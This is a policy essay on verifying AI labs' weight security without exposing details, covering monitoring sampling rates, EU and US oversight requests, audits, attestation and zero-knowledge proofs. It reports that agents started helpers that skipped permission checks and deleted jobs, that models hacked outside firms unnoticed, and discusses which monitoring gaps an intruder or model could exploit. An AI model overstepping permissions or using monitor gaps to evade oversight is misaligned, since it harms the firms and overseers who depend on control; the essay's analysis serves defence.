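| Traffic inside Anthropic | Share examined | Chance of examining one or more of 10 actions | Chance of examining one or more of 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
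| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| Other internal requests in which Claude uses tools | 0.2% | 2% | 86% |
| Everything else | 0.02% | 0.2% | 18% |

Like the guard's odds in the two-storeroom game, these rates would be safe to publish only if an intruder gained nothing by choosing one kind of traffic over another. That would require the rarely sampled traffic to be much less dangerous, and it apparently isn't. ai.rud.is points out that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all happened in traffic it sampled at 0.2 per cent. The published rates exposed a weakness to critics, but they would also show an intruder which route to take.

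Anthropic admitted that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but described them only in the unredacted report to keep them out of search engines and training data. An AI model trained on the details might know how to evade its own monitors. Labs now have to consider that future models can read anything they publish about their defences. By that reasoning, publishing the sampling rates was a risk too.

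Anthropic also described a gap in its monitoring. An employee whose AI use wasn't being logged gave an agent a loosely defined task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started helpers that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic noticed the deletion but didn't notice the agents. The company thinks the helper was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the helpers, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive machines.

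Anthropic disclosed an uncorrected gap in its monitoring but didn't say which employees or machines the monitoring misses. A thief therefore has a reason to look for the gap but doesn't know where it is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have kept such a defect secret.

### What Europe can demand

Regulators can obtain more than a lab chooses to publish. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. That duty began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

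The Commission can now demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. It can also fine a company for ignoring a request or answering it inaccurately, which gives the company's answers more weight than a voluntary report.

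By early September 2026 the Commission had sent its first formal requests. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that more than 30 companies received them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes one set of requests about copyright, sent to more than 30 companies, and another about security and safety, sent to a smaller group of developers that the Commission did not name. Nemko Digital's account is probably right, because it is more detailed and explains GRIP's figure, though it relies on reporting by the news site Euractiv.

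The security questions cover much of what a verifying state would want to know. The Commission asked how each lab protects its models and the buildings that house them, and what it does to prevent theft by people or by other AI systems. It also asked how much access the lab gives to outside evaluators, how it responds to their recommendations, and how it monitors use of a model after release.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said some developers got no request because they had already been in close dialogue with the Commission. The Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes such talks as its "first tool of choice". A lab may therefore have received a formal request because it had been less forthcoming than its rivals, not because its security was worse.

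Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, and none had answered when it published. All but Mistral are American. If any of those four received a request, a foreign authority was asking an American lab how it prevents theft, and the lab had to answer or risk a fine. That would be closer to the situation of a verifying state than anything the Americans or the IAEA did at foreign reactors.

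The Commission has leverage over AI labs because a lab that left Europe to avoid its requests would lose its European customers. A rival state where the lab sells nothing lacks this leverage. The Commission also asks its questions in writing, and the enforcement powers that WSGR Data Advisor lists do not include a right to inspect a data centre in person. Officials can compare different labs' answers, but a lab that wrongly believes it has capped the data flow through every exit from its network will report that in good faith.

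The answers will also be worth stealing, like the reports of unfixed flaws that worried the 56 experts. Descriptions of how several leading labs protect their weights would be fewer than those reports, but perhaps more interesting to a foreign intelligence service.

### Questions from American lawmakers

California relies more on publication. Its 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets developers design their own ways of managing risk but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those methods. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call the law a critical first step and note that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Two people who worked on the project have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, so the paper may be less critical of the labs than other sources are.

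Ziosi and colleagues count the level of detail in developers' published frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. Most of what outsiders learn about a lab's security depends on that level of detail. A developer can safely publish "we restrict access to the weights" without stating how many people have access, but that claim is nearly impossible to prove false.

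On 10 August 2026, a group of members of Congress wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about three incidents in which the company's models had hacked other firms without its knowledge. In the letter, which Rep. Casar's office (2026) published, they complained that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs. After Anthropic replied, they sent a follow-up letter, also from Rep. Casar's office, listing questions they thought the company had not fully answered.

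One of these questions was which internal systems a compromised model could reach. A complete answer would give an intruder who had already taken over a model part of a map of the network, so Anthropic had a good reason not to put it in a public letter. It could have offered the members a private briefing instead.

Most of the other questions were less risky to answer. The members asked what period, models and types of test Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs had covered, whether the company could now confirm that there had been only three incidents, and whether anyone had warned it beforehand. The answers might embarrass Anthropic, but they seem unlikely to help someone steal the weights. When a lab leaves harmless questions unanswered alongside dangerous ones, outsiders have more reason to suspect that it withholds the dangerous answers for convenience too.

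### Examiners who read the hidden text

A few outsiders see security details that the public can't. Anthropic holds several general security certificates, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, which required audits. It also hires people to attack its systems. In 2025, the company wrote that earlier outside audits of its ASL-3 design had produced "important suggestions" for improvement, but it didn't publish them.

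METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has seen more of the text that Anthropic withholds. It reviewed the part of the February report about AI doing AI research, using a version with five passages that the public version lacks, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic also gave it an internal review of the report and some monitoring results. METR was assessing how fast AI might speed up research, so its review does not show that the model weights are secure.

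A test of the monitoring system dealt more directly with security. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat it and found several new weaknesses. By August, Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR therefore probably knows of weaknesses that haven't been fixed, and a thief might find METR easier to rob than Anthropic.

Such examiners can also judge whether a lab is hiding too much. For an earlier pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the text it had redacted and asked it to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. An outsider who trusts METR doesn't have to rely only on the labels on the redactions. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, which might make it reluctant to object to a borderline cut.

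Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. The blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust did not request a review in August, and thinks it should next time. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also plans a review by at least one "disinterested external party" once its models can automate much of AI research.

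### Does secrecy hide weak security?

Labs argue that details help thieves, and their critics argue that outsiders can't trust claims they can't check. Both sides can find support in Anthropic's reports. The company wrote in 2025 that it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. A rule that two people must approve every access to the weights is much weaker if 40 accounts are exempt than if none are. Anthropic described the rule but didn't give the number of exceptions. A thief would gain little from that number without the names of the accounts, so a lab could publish it to satisfy its critics with little added risk.

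Anthropic has revealed failures that outsiders would probably never have discovered. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people hired by its data suppliers to rate Claude's answers used the model without the filters that usually block content about biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. In April 2026, contractors at some of the suppliers used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key that gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody gained access to the model weights.

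Anthropic published both accounts after closing the gaps, when a thief could no longer use them. They show that a lab can be candid about its mistakes without detailing how its defenses are laid out. Zvi had doubted the value of the Risk Reports but changed his mind because the company revealed so much that it did not have to. Still, he calls the August report moderately good news only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version cannot check.

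The US government has faced the same complaint. The White House discussed a framework for assessing new models' hacking abilities with OpenAI and Anthropic, asked labs to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, and kept the details private. Semafor reports that AI safety advocates objected, and notes that medicines aren't approved by secret methods. But it also argues that a government would want to keep some of this work private, because what officials learn about a model's hacking skills could be useful for attack and defence. This dispute is about testing models rather than guarding them, but in both cases publishing the method would let outsiders judge it while the individual results stayed secret.

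### What an ally gets to see

Britain's AI Security Institute has had unusually good access to American models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it tested Claude Mythos 5 with the normal safeguards removed and a live internet connection. In ten of 122 runs, most of them with Mythos 5, the models acted against real targets on the internet. Britain is a US ally, and few governments trust a foreign agency with a model in that condition.

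Five weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, although American bodies had access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chairman that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had been given the model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model.

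It happened again on 22 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models abroad until American officials had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its article. The Financial Times, citing British officials, had earlier linked the Mythos decision to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

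The institute still tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release that same month, and in December it published results for that model and a newer one. As Politico described it, the American request would have delayed British access rather than forbidden it.

This is only indirect evidence about lab security, because the institute asked to test models, not to see how the companies guard them. But testing is a smaller request, since a tester can send questions to a model that stays on the company's machines without learning how the network is laid out or who can copy the weights. If a close ally can lose that access in five weeks because of a decision in Washington, a rival can't count on a lab's goodwill for anything more sensitive. A verifying state would need its access written into an agreement that binds both the lab and its government.

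Such an agreement might change whom labs need to defend against. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic's policy says that labs with the most capable models should defend against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime. Those inside it "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If the same applied to states, a rival state would no longer count as a potential thief once it joined. But the regime would become credible only after its members had checked one another, so a lab would have to admit the first inspectors while it still had reason to treat them as potential thieves.

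## Can a lab prove that it is secure without handing over the details?

Even if a lab trusts its inspector, someone else might steal the inspector's files. In the United States, high-risk chemical plants had to send the government an assessment of their weaknesses and a plan for dealing with them. They submitted both through the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by the cybersecurity agency CISA. An intruder attacked the system between 23 and 26 January 2024.

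In a letter to the plants that June, CISA (2024) listed what the intruder might have seen: surveys of the chemicals at each site, the assessments and plans, and details of people whom the plants had submitted for checks against a terrorist watch list. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, an assessment could show where a plant's security features were, and a plan could name its types of lock, alarm and cybersecurity control, which would be very useful to a burglar.

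CISA found no evidence that the intruder took anything. He broke into a remote-access device made by Ivanti and used it several times over two days, but CISA found no sign that he got any further. CISA had also encrypted the files. But in a notice to Congress that April, the Department of Homeland Security wrote that CISA could see little of what happened inside the "antiquated" system, and so "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence" (attached to a letter from US Senator Charles Grassley, 2025). CISA had found copies of the encryption keys in the same system, though it believed the intruder could not see them. Nobody had identified him, but his methods resembled those of state-backed hackers.

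CISA took the system offline and later offered 18 months of identity protection to the 506,191 people whose details it held. It had never been authorised to collect their addresses, so it asked the plants to notify them voluntarily. In March 2025 Grassley complained that he still hadn't received the results of the technical investigation.

On 19 January, four days before the intrusion, CISA had ordered other agencies to deal with flaws in Ivanti's devices, and it says it quickly followed its own order. If the agency that tells the rest of the government how to protect its networks can lose control of such a device, a verifying state's inspectors could too. CISA was also keeping more than it needed. The files went back to 2007, and the plants had stopped submitting new ones six months before the attack. Inspectors could avoid this kind of loss by never taking copies.

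### Reading without copying

The simplest solution is for the inspector to read the lab's documents at the lab. The lab gives her a room and a screen, keeps her phone at the door and checks her notes when she leaves. Microsoft's centres in China, where officials could read its source code, worked similarly. The inspector can confirm that the lab has written down its rules, question the engineers about them, and check in person whether a server matches the lab's diagram.

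A reading room protects the lab from a burglary at the inspector's office, but it protects the lab less from her own government. She can't memorise 1,462 configuration files, the number that Salt Typhoon stole. But the facts that would help a thief most are short, such as the name of one engineer, the brand of a firewall, or the existence of a server that connects the office network to the weights. She could remember ten of those, so the lab still has to decide page by page what she may read.

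Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest limiting how much information auditors can send home, if necessary by physically isolating volunteers. If the lab held them until their knowledge was out of date, they might have to stay for a few weeks after reading a patch record and for months after seeing a network diagram, which few people would volunteer to do.

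An AI model could take the inspector's place, because its operators could wipe its memory after it had read everything and reported a conclusion. Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI agents would be reliable enough. AISI's exercise on its own platform suggests that models can now do part of the job, though with many false alarms. The lab would also have to be sure that the state hadn't trained the model to leak secrets through the wording of its conclusion, and the state would have to be sure that the lab hadn't tampered with the model.

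### Conclusions without the evidence

A lab can also show everything to an auditor who tells the state only her conclusions. Companies already reassure customers this way. Under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, an outside firm audits the company and issues a certificate that states which parts of the business it covers, but customers don't see the evidence. A SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes, contains more detail. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures, so companies usually make customers sign a confidentiality agreement before reading it. They can publish a shorter version, called SOC 3, which leaves out the tests.

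A lab could safely show a rival state its security certificate or the short version of its SOC 2 report. The full report is riskier. If the auditor found that two of 25 former employees still had working accounts, the state would learn that the lab is slow to close accounts, and its hackers would know to try the passwords of people who had recently left.

These audits aren't designed to show that a company can keep out a foreign intelligence service. ISO 27001 requires a company to assess its own risks and choose controls to match, so a company that doesn't plan for state hackers can still pass. Anthropic held both kinds of certificate while openly stating that its own security standard didn't cover states that target it. An auditor working for a verifying state would need a harder test, such as RAND's SL4. Scher and Thiergart list data centre security audits among their verification methods.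 They think it may be easy to confirm that a site can prevent chip theft, and harder to confirm the much higher security that the weights need.

*Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* proposes audits of AI companies' safety and security practices, with a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" that would show how much confidence each audit deserves. It also examines the risks of letting a company pay its own auditor. A rival state would see those risks at once, since an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to report favorably.

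The two governments could agree on a list of acceptable firms, excluding any bound by China's 48-hour rule, and let the verifying state choose one. Baker and colleagues expect labs to trust a third party more than a rival, but note that third parties may take longer to set up and lack the intelligence services of a major state. As a compromise, they suggest a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

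The auditor should leave her working papers at the lab, or they will become as tempting a target as the chemical plants' files. She should also send her conclusion to both governments at the same time, so that the lab's government can't suppress an unfavorable report, as the host of an IPPAS mission can.

### Twenty controls out of a hundred

A state that won't rely on an auditor could send its own inspector to test a sample of controls. Suppose a lab claims that all 100 of its controls work, but ten are faulty. The inspector picks 20 at random and sees the full evidence for each. The chance that all 20 are sound is 90/100 × 89/99 × ... × 71/81, or about 9.5 per cent. She therefore has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one fault, without seeing the details of the other 80 controls.

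The method works much less well when faults are rare.

| Faulty controls | Chance of finding at least one with 20 tests | With 50 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 68% | 97% |
| 2 | 36% | 75% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% |

If only one of the lab's 100 controls is faulty, the inspector's chance of finding it equals the share of controls she tests. To be 90 per cent sure of finding it, she would have to test 90 controls, which would leave the lab with hardly any secrets. Repeated visits don't avoid the problem. After five visits, each testing a new random draw of 20 controls, she would have a 67 per cent chance of finding the fault, but she would also have seen about 67 of the controls.

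Baker and colleagues have a similar worry about AI agreements in general, because methods that rely on random samples may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. A small violation may not matter much in arms control, but a thief may need only one faulty security control, though the lab's other defences might still stop him. Random checks are therefore better evidence that a lab is honest and generally careful than that nobody can break in.

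The inspector can always test the five most important controls, such as the cap on outgoing data, and choose 15 of the other 95 at random. This makes her more likely to catch a fault in those five. If ten of the other 95 are faulty, she still has an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one. The lab will know that she always tests the same five and will take special care of them, as the state wants.

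The lab must not be able to predict which controls will be drawn or rewrite its records afterwards. To make the draw fair, the two sides can each write down a secret number, reveal their numbers at the same time, and use the sum to select the controls. To keep the records fixed, the lab can use a technique that *VeriSBOM* (Castiglione, Ebrahimi and Khakpour, 2026) applies to lists of software.

The technique relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that, in practice, no second file can be found to match. The lab computes a fingerprint for each of its 100 records. It then joins the fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until only one is left. It gives this final fingerprint to the inspector before the draw. If she picks record 37, the lab shows her the record and the seven or so other fingerprints needed to recompute the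 final one. If the lab has changed even one letter of the record, her result won't match. The lab should first add a random number to each record. Otherwise she could guess what a neighbouring record says and check her guess against its fingerprint.

This doesn't stop a lab from writing false records in the first place. For each control the inspector picks, she should also look at the machine or watch an engineer use it.

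### What a chip can sign

An inspector can't examine thousands of machines by hand, but can check their software through remote attestation. When a suitable machine starts, its processor computes a fingerprint of the software being loaded and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The inspector's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model (2026)* explains that the strength of this evidence depends on the processor's design, how current the list is, and how far the inspector trusts the manufacturer.

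The technology has improved quickly. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that Nvidia's H100 chips already had the necessary protection in single-chip setups, and estimated that a version fit for verification was one to four years away. But a large model runs on many chips at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs (2026)* describes newer systems that also encrypt the links between the chips. The chips release the keys for a protected session only after the attestation checks succeed. *C8s (2026)* describes a design for a whole cluster in which each machine sends one report covering its main processor and its AI chips.

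An attestation can reveal which patches a machine has, though it doesn't reveal the weights. Anyone can compute the fingerprint of a commercial program, so a fingerprint that matches last month's version shows that the lab hasn't installed this month's patch. A rival that received one report per machine would have the patch record the lab wanted to hide. The lab could instead collect the reports on its own protected server and send the inspector only a total, such as "990 of 1,000 machines run approved software", with an attestation that the server counted correctly.

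Even a genuine total shows only which software the machines run, not whether that software is safe. The approved version may contain a flaw that nobody has found, or one that only an intelligence service knows about. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) also points out that attestation has traditionally covered a machine's state, not what the machine does later. An intruder who exploits a flaw after the machine has started may leave its signed report showing nothing wrong. The paper proposes a system that also checks whether an AI agent's actions fit the job it was given.

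The same hardware could let the lab and the state run a test together. In the method Baker and colleagues describe, both sides examine a program in advance and encrypt their data so that only this program, on particular hardware, can read it. The hardware runs the program and signs the result. AISI has piloted the idea with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined for confidential safety tests of AI models. For lab security, the program could read the lab's configuration files and report only whether they satisfy a rule.

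A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but twenty can identify one possibility among about a million if the inspector chooses the questions freely. The lab should therefore agree to the questions in advance and limit their number. More ambitious tests, such as using hardware to verify an AI workload in detail without looking at the customer's code or data, may have to wait. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* cites an assessment that nobody can do this yet, though the technology is getting close.

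All of this depends on a chip that the lab's own government might attack. Designers of attestation systems often ignore that possibility. *PAL\*M (2026)*, a method of attesting the properties of large models, assumes that Nvidia's hardware is trustworthy and does not consider physical attacks. But a lab keeps its machines in its own building, where it could tamper with them for months. Researchers have extracted the signing keys from fully updated server processors and then run AI workloads outside the protected area while still passing Nvidia's attestation.

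Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips or the next generation will be secure enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of this technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, so a fix could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. The Chinese government also has little reason to believe a signature that traces back to Nvidia, an American company, and the US government would have the same doubts about a chip from Huawei.

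### Proofs about hidden files

A lab could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Castiglione and colleagues built a prototype for proving that none of a company's software has a published flaw, without revealing what software it uses. They start with a tree of fingerprints for every package in a public software repository. An independent auditor publishes a matching tree that marks which packages satisfy a rule, such as having no published flaw. The company then proves that every item on its hidden list is in the repository's tree and has a passing mark at the same position in the auditor's tree. The person checking the proof needs only the final fingerprint of each tree and never sees the name of a package.

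The proof depends on the accuracy of the auditor's marks, which may be out of date the next morning if someone publishes a new flaw. It also covers only the list, not the machines themselves, so it will still succeed if a forgotten server runs old software that isn't on the list. The inspector therefore needs random checks or attestation to confirm that the list is complete.

*zkSBOM (2026)* describes a method that lets an inspector ask whether a lab uses a particular software component. The lab first commits to its full list of components without showing it, so that it can't change the list later. When the inspector names a component, the lab proves whether it is on the list, without revealing even the list's length. After a serious flaw makes the news, she could ask whether the lab has the affected program. But she could also ask about a firewall in which her government secretly has a zero-day.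 The lab should therefore answer only about components with published flaws, and only after it has had time to install the patch.

In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) show how to prove facts about a system's behaviour without revealing the system. One of their examples is a program that asks another computer for a connection and tries again if it gets no reply. To prove that the program can't wait for ever, they assign a number to each of its states. As the program runs, the number never rises, and it falls with each further step of waiting. It can't drop below zero, so the waiting has to end. The numbers are public, and the proof shows that every step of the hidden program follows these rules. A lab might one day use this method to prove that its access system always withdraws permission to use the weights after a while.

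Labs are not close to being able to do this. Within two hours, the most general version of the method could handle systems with about 4,000 states, which is as many as 12 on-off switches can produce. A version for programs written in a restricted form could handle about two million states, or 21 switches. A single server has many more than 21 settings.

Berrang and colleagues also warn that, although the proof itself reveals nothing, someone might be able to reconstruct the hidden system from the published rule or numbers. Nobody has a systematic way to choose rules and numbers that prevent this. For example, a rule that the maintenance server may reach the weights only at night reveals that a maintenance server can reach them. A lab that fails to produce a proof may still be following the rule, because the method can't always find suitable numbers.

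Proving things about networks is harder than proving things about programs. *Topology-Hiding Connectivity-Assurance for QKD Inter-Networking (2026)* uses zero-knowledge proofs to give assurance about how a network is connected while hiding its layout. A lab at SL5 would instead need to prove that its weights have no connection to the outside. That is harder because the lab has to account for every cable, whereas one known route is enough to prove that two machines are connected. A mathematical proof can't detect a cable that is missing from the lab's records.

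Another obstacle is the computation that zero-knowledge proofs require. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls such proofs about AI models "prohibitive" compared with attestation. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) considers full zero-knowledge audits worth the computation when an auditor requests one on a particular occasion. Proving something about a lab's configuration would therefore become practical for an annual inspection long before it became practical every hour.

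### What a state could use now

A state that wanted to verify a lab's security this year would have to rely mostly on people. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of their methods need years of research before they can be used, but they stress that physical access to data centres can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues also expect that technical methods could be evaded until much more research is done, and they rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as closest to ready.

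Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers would be well suited to revealing whether most employees follow security rules that affect their daily work, though they did not set out to cover the general cybersecurity of AI companies. An engineer can report, without describing the network, that nobody has asked her for a security key in months. A whistleblower programme would also make it riskier for a lab to prepare false records for an inspector, because several employees would probably have to help.

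*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors (2026)* proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, instead of each chip or server, to avoid having to trust the chips. The aim is to check that the data centre runs only the AI work it has declared. Stolen weights would normally have to cross the same link, so a device there that both governments had examined might also be able to confirm that outgoing data stays under a cap. The device would miss data that left by any route the lab had forgotten or hidden, and the lab would have to be sure that the device didn't give the other government a way in.

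Inspectors need to keep some of their methods secret too, because a lab that knows exactly how they will test it can prepare for the test instead of improving its security. But the lab has to know something about the tests to be sure the inspectors won't use them to steal information. Baker and colleagues suggest that the ideal may be to let the public examine some details of the verification methods and keep others confidential.

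### When a check fails

A failed check can help a thief even if the method was designed to reveal nothing. In the example with ten faulty controls, an inspector who tests 20 will find two faults on average and can estimate that about eight remain among the rest. If a lab sent out daily totals of approved machines, a rival would see which day 30 servers fell behind. If the lab sent no total that day, the rival could guess that some machines had failed the check.

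The two governments could agree to give the lab time for repairs. RAND's rule for SL3 allows seven days for critical fixes, so the lab might report only the machines that had missed that deadline. An inspector who finds a fault in person could agree not to contact her government until the engineers have fixed it. That would work for a wrongly set permission, which takes an hour to correct, but not for a network that needs months of rebuilding. During the rebuilding, the lab would need some temporary protection, such as a lower cap on outgoing data.

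A verifying state should expect some failures. If each of 1,000 servers has a 1 per cent chance of missing its deadline in a given month, a month with no failures should happen about once in 23,000 months. A lab that reports a year with no failures has probably either set itself very easy checks or faked the results.
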